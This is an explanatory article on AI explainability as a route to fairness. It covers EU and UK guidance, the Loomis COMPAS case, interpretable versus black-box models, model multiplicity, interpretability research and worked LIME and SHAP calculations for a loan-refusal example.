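# Explainability of AI decisions as a requirement for fairness

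## What the explainability requirement asks for

Explainability is the ability of those who build or use an AI system to give reasons for its output. Banks, employers, hospitals and public offices use such systems when deciding who gets a loan, an interview, a treatment or a benefit. Since the late 2010s, governments and expert bodies have asked these organizations to account for the results, partly for the sake of fairness. The reasoning is that a person who can see how a decision was made can also see whether it was unjust and do something about it.

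The European Union's best-known statement of the explainability requirement is the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed. The guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Explainability is part of the transparency requirement, while fairness is listed separately with diversity and non-discrimination. The guidelines are not legally binding, though separate laws require explanations for some decisions. In July 2020 the group turned the guidelines into a checklist that organisations can use to assess themselves. The Commission's *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reported that, according to feedback on the guidelines, existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency or traceability.

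### A lender and its model

A lender might score loan applicants with a model, a mathematical procedure that takes in information about a case and returns an output. Developers build the model by running a learning program on training data, here the records of past loans and whether each borrower repaid. The program adjusts the model until its outputs fit those records, so nobody at the lender writes its rules by hand. Each piece of information the model receives about an applicant, such as income or postcode, is called a feature.

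The lender's model returns a score from 0 to 100, and the lender approves anyone who scores 40 or more. A reference applicant, with an ordinary income and no missed payments, scores 60 and gets the loan. Another applicant, with a low income and a missed payment, scores 20, and the lender refuses her. An explanation of that refusal has to account for the 20 points between her score and the cut-off or, if it compares her with the reference applicant, the 40 points between their scores.

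### The wording of the guidelines

PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, reproduces the explainability passage almost verbatim. In that version, explainability covers "the technical processes of an AI system and the related human decisions". On the technical side, people should be able to understand and trace the system's decisions. Whenever a system has a significant impact on someone's life, it should be possible to demand a suitable explanation of how it reached its decision. The explanation should be timely and suit the expertise of the recipient, such as a layperson, regulator or researcher. The refused applicant and a regulator inspecting the lender would therefore get different explanations of the same score.

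As part of explaining "related human decisions", the experts wanted organisations to say how far the system influences their own decision-making. A lender would have to disclose whether a score of 20 alone decides the outcome or whether a loan officer also reads the rest of the file and sometimes overrules the score. The experts also wanted an account of the design choices, such as why the cut-off is 40 and not 35, or why the developers included postcode among the features. And they wanted the rationale for deploying the system at all, which for a lender might be lower costs or fewer bad loans. Knowing the model's arithmetic perfectly might not be enough for an engineer to answer any of these questions, and a manager could answer them all without it.

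This division goes back to the December 2018 draft, in which the High-Level Expert Group on AI distinguished "technological" transparency from "business model" transparency. The first makes a system auditable and intelligible to people with different levels of expertise, and the second informs people of the intentions of those who develop and deploy it. The audit covered both the algorithm and the procedures by which data reached it. The experts put both kinds of transparency under a principle called explicability, a word they borrowed from AI4People, a 2018 project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. That project had added explicability, as a fifth principle for AI, to four established principles of medical ethics (do good, do no harm, respect autonomy, be just).

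Guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, similarly defines transparency in two parts. The first is knowing how and why a model behaved as it did in a given context, and the second is being able to justify both the process behind the system and its outcome. Justification is a stricter requirement than explanation, because the lender may openly state that it marks people down for a single missed payment, in terms everyone understands, and the practice may still be indefensible.

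The limits of the requirement are vague. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper that endorsed the seven requirements on the day the guidelines came out, calls for explainability only "to the extent possible". According to the guidelines, a more explainable system may be less accurate, and organisations might have to trade one quality against the other. How much anyone must do also depends on the stakes. In the Commission's example, a system that recommends an unsuitable book needs less supervision than one that could misdiagnose a cancer. A loan refusal falls somewhere between the two, presumably closer to the misdiagnosis for a family that needs the money, but the explainability passage gives no threshold for a "significant" impact.

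### Traceability and communication

Under transparency the guidelines list two further duties, and people easily confuse both with explainability.

Traceability means that the organisation documents its data sets, how it gathered and labelled them (the lender labels each past loan as repaid or not), the algorithm, and the resulting decisions. When a decision turns out to be wrong, these records help people find the cause and prevent a repetition. Auditors can also examine them. But even a complete log may not explain a decision. The lender's log may show that a particular version of the model received the applicant's income and payment history and returned 20, without showing how much the missed payment affected that result.

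Communication concerns what people should know about the system in general. An AI system should not pass itself off as human, and where fundamental rights require it, people should have the option of dealing with a human instead. Users should also know what the system can and cannot do, including how accurate it is. The European Commission adds that they should know who is responsible for it. A lender could meet all of this with a notice on its website telling applicants that a model scores them and how often it errs, but the woman with the score of 20 would still not know why she got it.

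### What counts as unfair

Fairness, the other half of the expectation, has several meanings, and explanations do not serve them equally well.

Protected attributes are characteristics, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids discrimination. A lender's model can still discriminate after these are removed from its features, because other features can act as proxies, which carry information about a protected attribute because they are correlated with it. Where ethnic groups live in different districts, for example, a model that receives postcodes can treat the groups differently without ever receiving anyone's ethnicity. Training data can also introduce unfairness. The European Commission warned that data sets may contain "inadvertent historic bias" and that systems which perpetuate it could discriminate directly or indirectly.

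Group fairness means that some measured rate is equal across groups. The simplest such rate is the approval rate. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan and the lender approves 50 of each, so the approval rates are equal. Suppose also that 50 of the men and 80 of the women would have repaid, and that the lender refused 5 of those men and 30 of those women. A man who would have repaid had a 10% chance of refusal, while a woman who would have repaid had a 37.5% chance. These error rates differ even though the approval rates match, so anyone who calls a lender fair to women has to say which rate they mean. Error rates are also harder to measure, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

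Procedural fairness concerns how someone reaches a decision, whatever the outcome. It includes whether an applicant gets reasons, and whether she can correct a mistake in her file or have someone review the decision. Citron and Pasquale, two American law professors, argued for safeguards of this kind in *The Scored Society* (2014), a study of the scores that companies assign to borrowers, tenants and job seekers. They observed that American credit law concentrates on people's credit history and pays little attention to how companies derive scores from it. They wanted to apply the American tradition of due process, which entitles a person facing a serious official decision to a fair procedure. Regulators would test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and individuals would have a meaningful chance to challenge their scores.

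A lender can do well on group fairness and badly on procedural fairness, or the reverse. It might have equal error rates for men and women but never give anyone a reason. Or it might send every refused applicant a considerate letter and hear every appeal, while its model rejects creditworthy women at nearly four times the rate for men. An honest explanation is part of a fair procedure, so it has some worth even if the refusal stands. But it doesn't improve group fairness by itself, because the error rates change only when somebody changes the model, the cut-off or the decisions.

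### Four steps from explanation to a fairer decision

The Commission's 2019 paper does not describe how an explanation would bring about that change. Its paragraph on fairness covers biased data, diverse design teams and consultation, but does not mention explanation. Redress for people harmed by a system appears in yet another place, under accountability.

Other guidance contains more of the missing reasoning. In *The principles to follow*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, tells organisations to give truthful and meaningful explanations in a suitable form and at the right time. In its standard *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also aims to let people challenge outcomes. Together, these aims imply a chain of four steps.

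1. The explanation is true to the system. If the lender tells the applicant that her income and her missed payment led to the refusal, those features really did lower her score.
2. Someone can read the unfairness in it. This might be the applicant, but it might also be a loan officer, an auditor or a regulator.
3. That person can act, for example by lodging an appeal or ordering an inspection.
4. The lender then corrects the decision and, if the fault lies in the model, the model as well.

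Later sections test these steps, each of which can fail independently, against the evidence. The lender might cite income when the model's output depended mostly on postcode. Even if the lender cites income truthfully, the applicant sees only her own case and cannot know that women with her record fare worse than men with the same record. A regulator could find that pattern if it had the legal power to examine thousands of cases. An applicant who spots a real error may have no one to report it to, or may get a review in which a loan officer glances at the score and confirms it.

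If each of the four steps in this chain succeeded in 80% of the unfair cases that reached it, only about 41% of unfair decisions would be corrected (0.8⁴). The 80% is invented, but the arithmetic is a reason to be wary of evidence about a single step. If people in an experiment understand an explanation well, we learn little about how many refusals a lender will reverse.

The later steps also need someone with the authority and the will to change the result, which no explanation can supply. *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, an article about automated decisions in government, points out that treating transparency as the natural remedy assumes the underlying problem is a lack of information. That assumption suits the first half of the chain but fits the second half poorly, because an applicant who knows exactly why she scored 20 still depends on someone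 at the lender to change her score.

The first half may not even be necessary. Walmsley, in *AI and the Value of Transparency*, tentatively suggests that where people cannot understand a system, the best course is to make its outputs open to challenge, and that this may still secure justice, fairness or impartiality. The refused applicant could ask a loan officer to reopen her file, prove that the missed payment was a bank's clerical error, and get her loan without anyone looking inside the model. That seems right, but she would need to know or guess that the missed payment had counted against her, or she would have little reason to bring it up.

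## Why complex models resist explanation

Explaining a model's output truthfully requires finding out what the model did. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, described three obstacles to this. An organisation may keep its model secret, the people affected may lack the technical knowledge to read it, or the model may be so large, and so different in form from human reasoning, that even its developers cannot follow how it turns an input into an output. A court order can end secrecy, and an expert can make up for an applicant's lack of training, but neither helps much if the lender's own engineers cannot explain the applicant's score.

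Engineers call a model a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. The term causes confusion because it covers secret models as well as complicated ones, and a secret model may be simple.

### Secrecy in the Loomis case

The best-known dispute over a secret model is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in 2016. Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a tool that rates a defendant's likelihood of offending again from 1 to 10. Loomis scored as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime, and Loomis's record when he ruled out probation. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the weighting of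 the answers as a trade secret, and Loomis appealed on the ground that he could not check the accuracy of information used against him.

The court ruled against Loomis, pointing out that he could verify the 21 answers listed in his report, such as his 12 previous arrests, and could argue against the scores with other evidence. That protects a defendant against a mistake in his file, but not against a badly chosen weight. The secrecy also hindered a fairness complaint, because the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared each offender with others of the same gender.

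The court attached conditions. Judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for a sentence. Reports must also warn them that the weights are secret and that some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. But the sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, so a full account of the tool might not have changed the outcome for Loomis.

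The court's limited knowledge was also a problem. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". She also said the court had made a mistake in turning down Northpointe's offer of a written submission.

Disclosure would probably have made COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for predicting reoffending, much easier to explain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concluded from the tool's documentation that people could interpret the model if Northpointe published it. Many newer models are so complex that they would remain black boxes even if they were fully published.

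### A scorecard, an ensemble and a neural network

A points scorecard is about the easiest kind of model to follow. Rudin gives a five-line example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Three lines each add a point for an aspect of the person's arrest record, one adds a point for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and one subtracts a point for release at 40 or over. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets 2 points, which corresponds to a 73.1% risk of arrest. Anyone can redo that sum and see what each line contributed.

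A lender's scorecard might start everyone at 60 points, take off 25 for a low income and 15 for a missed payment, and refuse anyone who scores below 40. An applicant with a low income and a missed payment gets 60 − 25 − 15 = 20 and is refused. She can see that clearing up the missed payment would raise her score only to 35, which is still below the cut-off.

An ensemble of decision trees is harder to explain. A decision tree is a flow chart of yes/no questions that ends in a number, and an ensemble combines the numbers from many trees. In boosting, a common way to build an ensemble, the learning program builds each new tree to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. If the lender has 500 trees, each six questions deep, a reader would have to answer 3,000 questions and add up 500 numbers to retrace one score. Each question is easy to understand, such as whether the applicant earns less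 than 1,900 a month. But income may come up in 300 of the trees, with different thresholds and after different earlier questions. The reader could find its overall effect only by recalculating the score at many incomes, and the answer might hold only for people whose other details resemble the applicant's.

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight set during training, adds the products and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. A small network with 20 features, two layers of 100 units and one output has 12,100 such weights. Someone with a calculator could reproduce the network's score exactly and still learn very little, because the intermediate numbers don't correspond to concepts people have names for. Each unit in the first layer produces a weighted mixture of all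 20 features, and each unit in the second layer mixes those mixtures. Burrell looked inside a network that reads handwritten digits and found that its units did not pick out the loops or strokes a person might use to describe a 6 or a 7.

People cannot reliably tell what a unit in a neural network represents just by watching when it becomes active. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, used small artificial networks to show how this can happen. A network can represent more concepts than it has units if it stores each concept as a pattern across several units and lets the patterns overlap. The overlaps cause errors when many concepts occur together, but most concepts are absent from any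 one input, so the errors usually stay small. As a result, a single unit belongs to many patterns, and its activity alone does not reveal which of them is present.

### Interactions and correlated features

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. On the scorecard, a missed payment lowers everyone's score by 15 points. A decision tree can check for missed payments only on its low-income branch, so a missed payment affects the result only for people with low incomes.

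Suppose that in the lender's ensemble a low income or a missed payment alone lowers the score from 60 to 50, but the two together lower it to 20. The refused applicant has both. Her missed payment lowered her score by 10 points if the comparison starts from someone with an ordinary income and a clean record, and by 30 if it starts from someone with her low income and a clean record. Both answers are correct. Of the 40 points she lost, 20 come from the combination, and any explanation that gives each feature one number has to divide them between the two features by some convention.

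A model with 20 features has 190 pairs of features and 1,140 groups of three that might interact. A person could check only a few of these.

Correlation is a separate difficulty, and it affects even simple models. Suppose low incomes and poor districts nearly always go together in the lender's records. Write *i* for income and *d* for the wealth of the district, with −1 for low, 0 for ordinary and +1 for high, and consider two models for applicants without missed payments:

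- Model A: score = 60 + 20*i*
- Model B: score = 60 + 30*i* − 10*d*

| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, poor district | 40 (income −20) | 40 (income −30, district +10) |
| Low income, rich district | 40 (income −20) | 20 (income −30, district −10) |

The two models give the first applicant matching scores, but Model A ignores her district while Model B counts it in her favor. If almost everyone in the records resembles her, the records provide little evidence of which model is better. The second applicant would get the loan under Model A but not under Model B. District is also a likely proxy for ethnic origin, so a regulator would care a good deal about which model the lender had chosen.

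Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), calculated when such reversals can occur in one family of linear models. They considered every model whose error is within a small amount ε of the minimum. If a feature is uncorrelated with the others, its weight can vary across a range of width 2√(ε/(*v* + α)), where *v* is the average of the feature's squared values and α is a penalty that discourages large weights. If the feature is positively correlated with another, the range widens as the correlation grows. A feature's contribution in these models is its weight times its value, so if the range includes zero, the feature can count in the applicant's favor in one model and against her in another with nearly the same error.

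### Equally accurate models, different reasons

*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) defines model multiplicity as the existence of equally accurate models that differ in their internal workings or predictions. It describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every applicant in the data, although one model's predictions were explained by gender and the other's by income and tax payments.

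Multiplicity arises partly from developers' choices, such as which features to include and what type of model to train. But *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) also lists noise in the data and the random numbers used in training, so multiplicity can persist after developers have fixed everything else. Brunet and colleagues trained 200 neural networks on the same artificial data, changing only the random seed, which determines those numbers. They kept the top 3%, whose accuracy ranged only from 93.3% to 93.6%. For some inputs, these networks made the same prediction but differed sharply in which changes to the input would raise or lower it. Good models can therefore reach the same decision for different reasons.

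This is not a quirk of artificial data. The same researchers found inconsistent and even contradictory explanations on three datasets for assessing risk in areas such as credit and insurance. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the ten best models on each of 81 datasets and reported that explanations may vary substantially between models that predict equally well. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers on the subject and reached a similar conclusion about feature attributions, the explanations that give each feature a number for its contribution. They add that advice on what an applicant should change, when based on one model, often fails under an equally good one. That is awkward for a lender that retrains its model every few months. (Even with the model fixed, SHAP, a popular attribution method, can list different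 reasons for the same loan refusal when someone runs it twice, according to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026).)

A particular explanation can still be true. If the lender deployed Model B, then income and district did produce the second applicant's refusal. But she can fairly ask why Model B should decide her case when Model A was just as accurate and would have approved her. Black and colleagues regard this as a problem of justification, which no explanation of Model B can solve because the answer depends on how the lender chose the model. They also note that if several models are equally accurate, the lender can choose the one that discriminates least without losing accuracy.

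### The dispute over interpretable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should stop trying to explain black boxes and use interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly. One of her reasons concerns post-hoc explanations, which come from a separate method applied to a finished black box. If the explanations matched the black box in every case, people could use the explanation method as the model and discard the black box. If they match in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and an applicant can't know whether hers is among them.

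Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are necessarily more accurate than interpretable models, at least for data whose features are already meaningful. The belief is common, and the EU's ethics guidelines also suggest it. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she and her colleagues found that the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. They gained more by reading their models to find errors in the data and then correcting them. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models did as well as black boxes on FICO's data, and a team that included Rudin won a prize with an interpretable model.

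Her most striking example is a three-rule replacement for COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This is weaker evidence about machine learning than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS largely by hand and the comparison did not test the rules against a modern ensemble. It is better evidence about fairness, because anyone reading the rules can see that they treat a 19-year-old man more harshly than a 19-year-old woman, whereas the lawyers in Loomis could not establish how gender entered the COMPAS score.

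Long questionnaires also make clerical errors more likely. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A defendant or loan applicant who can redo the whole calculation is more likely to notice a mistake.

Rudin's theory of why simple models often do so well starts from multiplicity. If the data allow a large and varied set of accurate models, that set probably contains a simple one. She presents this as a conjecture, and finding the simple model can take a lot of work. The program behind the three rules searches for the list that minimises

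share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of the training cases to be included. The number of possible rule lists is enormous. The program solved the Florida problem in under a minute, but many organisations have nobody trained to build such models. Companies also have little reason to build them, because it is hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. As a milder alternative, she suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

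*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for the best black box and 0.900 for an interpretable model. The AUC is the probability that a model correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of cases with different outcomes, such as one borrower who defaults and one who repays. The black box would therefore rank about 17 more pairs correctly in every 1,000. This does not contradict Rudin, who denies only that a trade-off is inevitable, but a large lender might well want the better ranking, and so might the creditworthy people it would otherwise refuse.

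The paper then defends the combination that Rudin rejects. Its researchers turned the explanations of the black box into a predictor and found that it performed nearly as well as the black box. They conclude that an organisation can keep the accuracy and lose little of what an interpretable model would have revealed. This is a fair reply to the charge that explanations are generally poor, but it is less reassuring to an applicant who worries that the explanation she received is an exception, because the result is an average over many cases.

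Models described as interpretable can also be hard to interpret. An additive model learns a curve for each feature and adds up their values, and some versions add a surface for certain pairs of features. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, observes that the surfaces learned by standard methods are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret meaningfully or check against their knowledge of the field. He restricted each surface to a simple bell-like shape and, on six benchmarks, matched the accuracy of standard additive models without pairs and came close to that of models with them. A lender that calls its model interpretable may still need to show the regulator that someone has been able to interpret it.

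### Tables, images and text

Most of this evidence concerns tabular data, which have a row for each applicant and a column for each feature. Loan, benefit and insurance decisions often rest on such data. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), boosted trees generally outperform neural networks on tables, and additive models remain competitive, particularly when the dataset is small. A lender's realistic choice is therefore usually between an ensemble, such as boosted trees, and a simpler model.

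Individual inputs in images and text mean almost nothing alone, unlike income, which an applicant can understand and dispute as a reason for a decision. A short list of rules about the brightness of single pixels in a chest X-ray would be useless to a doctor. The network has to build its own intermediate concepts from the pixels, and people have trouble interpreting those concepts. Rudin mentions an X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition.

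She accepts that neural networks have large advantages with images but thinks they can be made more interpretable. Her group built networks that classify birds by comparing parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular sparrow species, and adding up the similarities. These were about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from. The reader still has to trust the network's measure of similarity between two heads, but that is much less to trust than the whole classification.

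### Inside large neural networks

Large language models, which some employers use to screen CVs, have billions of weights, and nobody has an equally capable interpretable substitute, so researchers have tried to decode the networks themselves. A common approach is to train a second network to rewrite the activity of the first as a combination of a few patterns from a very long list, in the hope that each pattern corresponds to one concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million patterns from the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened it, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated answers, which showed that the pattern influenced the output.

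*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traces how patterns affect one another. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a pattern for Texas became active on the way to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is a strong form of explanation because the researchers predicted the effect of a change inside the network and then observed it. But their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours.

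Other laboratories had mixed results. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that such patterns were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler technique, and it cut back its work on them. In November 2025 OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to read by training small language models with nearly all their weights at zero. The researchers could then isolate the few units responsible for a simple task, such as choosing the right mark to close a quotation, but these models need far more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability.

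Ranking job applicants is far more complex than choosing a quotation mark, since a CV contains hundreds of words and an employer may receive thousands of CVs. A researcher might find a pattern in the network for women's names and see that it was active for one candidate, but would still have to trace its effect on her ranking, and the route might differ for the next candidate. The employer can far more easily ask the model to write out its reasons, but that text is another output of the same network and may not match the computation that produced the ranking.

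## How an explanation of a single decision is computed

An organisation can explain a single output of a black-box model without working out how the model operates internally. It runs the model on altered versions of the case, records how the output changes, and summarises the results in a readable form. LIME and SHAP, which *P²CE* (2026) counts among the most widely used methods, summarise them as feature attributions. A counterfactual explanation instead states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In their general form, all three methods only require querying the model, so they work on both ensembles and neural networks.

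Suppose the lender has retrained its ensemble, which now gives these scores to four applicants who are alike in every other respect:

| Income | Payment record | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 60 | Approve |
| Low | Clean | 50 | Approve |
| Ordinary | Missed payment | 45 | Approve |
| Low | Missed payment | 20 | Refuse |

The refused applicant is in the last row. A low income alone lowers the score by 10 points and a missed payment alone lowers it by 15, but together they lower it by 40, so 15 of the points she lost come from the combination.

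### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one case, just as a curve looks almost straight from close up. LIME fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the black box's outputs near that case and uses it as the explanation.

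The user supplies the case, a measure of distance, the number of altered versions to generate, and the maximum number of features the explanation may contain. The program then takes four steps.

1. It generates altered versions of the case by switching some of its features off. In a text this means deleting words, and for the loan applicant it could mean replacing her low income with an ordinary one.
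2. It runs the black box on each version and records the score.
3. It gives each version a weight, which is larger the closer the version is to the original case.
4. It selects the features that best account for the scores and fits a linear model to the weighted results.

The output is one number for each selected feature. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]² + Ω(*g*), with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

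Here *x* is the original case, *z* is an altered version, and *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which original features *z* keeps. *f*(*z*) is the black box's score for *z*, *D* is the distance between *x* and *z*, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which in the standard form rules out surrogates with too many features.

With two features there are only four versions, so the loan calculation can use each of them once. Let *D*² be the number of features changed and let σ be 1. The applicant's own record then has a weight of 1, the two records with one change have 0.37 each, and the record with both changes has 0.14. The best-fitting surrogate is roughly

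score = 68 − 21 (if income is low) − 26 (if there is a missed payment)

This gives the applicant a score of 21, close to her real score of 20. It is less accurate for the reference applicant, giving him 68 instead of his real score of 60, because the fit puts little weight on cases far from hers.

The numbers depend on the width. With σ at 0.5 they become −24.7 and −29.7, close to the 25 and 30 points she would gain by fixing one problem while the other remained. With a very large σ, all four records count almost equally and the numbers shrink to −17.5 and −22.5. No one can tell from the lender's records which width is right, so an explanation that omits the width and the distance measure is hard to check. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) reports both a width of 0.5 and its distance measure, the largest difference in any one feature.

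For a rejected applicant in a German credit dataset, LIME gave the size of the requested loan a weight of +0.0614, meaning that a larger request counted in the applicant's favor. Few lenders would defend such a rule, but raising the requested amount by 38 did in fact lead the model to accept the applicant.

LIME is especially useful to developers looking for faults like this. Ribeiro and his colleagues examined a model that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanations indicated that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The developers could not have detected this from the accuracy figure alone. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

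The method has two well-known weaknesses. First, it normally draws the altered versions at random, so the explanation contains sampling error, one of several sources of uncertainty that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found LIME less stable than SHAP. Second, a linear surrogate fits badly where the black box has strong interactions even close to the case. In the loan example, no linear formula can reproduce all four scores. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest telling users how well the surrogate fits, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a more flexible surrogate.

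### Shapley values and SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a game theory result from 1953, Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing. SHAP treats features as the players and divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among them.

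The calculation starts from the reference applicant and switches his features to the refused applicant's values one at a time. Each feature's contribution is the change in the score when its turn comes. Since that change depends on the order, the method averages over all possible orders. Two features have only two:

| Order | Income | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 → 50: −10 | 50 → 20: −30 | −40 |
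| Missed payment first | 45 → 20: −25 | 60 → 45: −15 | −40 |
| Average | −17.5 | −22.5 | −40 |

In the explanation, her income therefore accounts for 17.5 of the points she lost and her missed payment for 22.5. Each number is the feature's effect on its own (10 or 15 points) plus half of the 15 points that come from the combination of the two.

For any number of features *M*, the contribution of feature *i* is

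φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that excludes *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The term *v*(*S*) is the score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. In the loan example, each fraction is ½.

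One could divide the 15 shared points differently, for instance by assigning them all to the missed payment. The argument for averaging is that no other method of its class has all three of the following properties. The contributions add up exactly to the difference in scores. A feature that is absent from the case gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number does not fall. Lundberg and Lee derived this uniqueness from earlier theorems in game theory. These properties make the division consistent, but the lender still has to choose the reference values, which the theorem does not determine.

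Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the weights are set in a particular way, a version called Kernel SHAP. The original case and the fully reset case get infinite weight, so the surrogate must match both scores exactly. In the loan example, it must return 20 for the applicant and 60 for the reference applicant, and the best fit that does so again gives −17.5 and −22.5.

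An exact calculation quickly becomes slow as the number of features grows. A model with 20 features has 1,048,576 sets of features to consider, so general-purpose programs use only a sample of them. Faster methods exist for particular types of model. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) used one that computes exact Shapley values for an ensemble of trees, and it took under 50 milliseconds per transaction on fraud data.

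Changing a feature can change a model's output by a different amount than the feature's SHAP value, though people easily misread the value as a forecast of that change. The applicant's income has a SHAP value of −17.5, but raising it to the ordinary level would gain her 25 points, from 20 to 45. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of a model that predicts heart disease. One man's predicted risk fell when the researchers raised his age and left everything else alone, because changing one feature can alter the SHAP values of all the others. Among patients similar to him, the SHAP values for age rose with age, so a doctor might have concluded that the model would predict a higher risk for him if he were older. That reading is correct only for additive models, in which features do not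 interact.

### How the reference case changes the answer

Every attribution explains how an output differs from a baseline. Lundberg and Lee use the model's average output as the baseline. If the lender's average score were 55, the contributions would add up to a fall of 35, not 40. The average includes the scores of other refused applicants, so it is an awkward baseline for explaining a refusal.

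In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo instead compare the refused applicant with one accepted applicant, real or constructed, using the averaging shown above. They report that lenders commonly construct this accepted applicant from values at or near the best in the data, and suggest that medians might be more reasonable. Another option is to use the accepted applicant most similar to the refused one.

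For the refused applicant, the choice of reference can change the main reason:

| Reference applicant | Income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary income, clean record (score 60) | −17.5 | −22.5 |
| Low income, clean record (score 50) | 0 | −30 |
| Ordinary income, missed payment (score 45) | −25 | 0 |

All three rows correctly describe the same model and the same refusal. A feature that the applicant shares with the reference case gets zero, even if the lender counts it heavily against applicants.

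Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the choice of comparison group changes the leading reason for a refusal. They simulated credit records, declined the riskiest 20% of applicants, and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. The leading reason differed between the two methods for 32% of applicants. When they kept the same reference cases but replaced the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data, the leading reason stayed the same for 93%. The choice of comparison group therefore changed the leading reason more often than the model's errors did.

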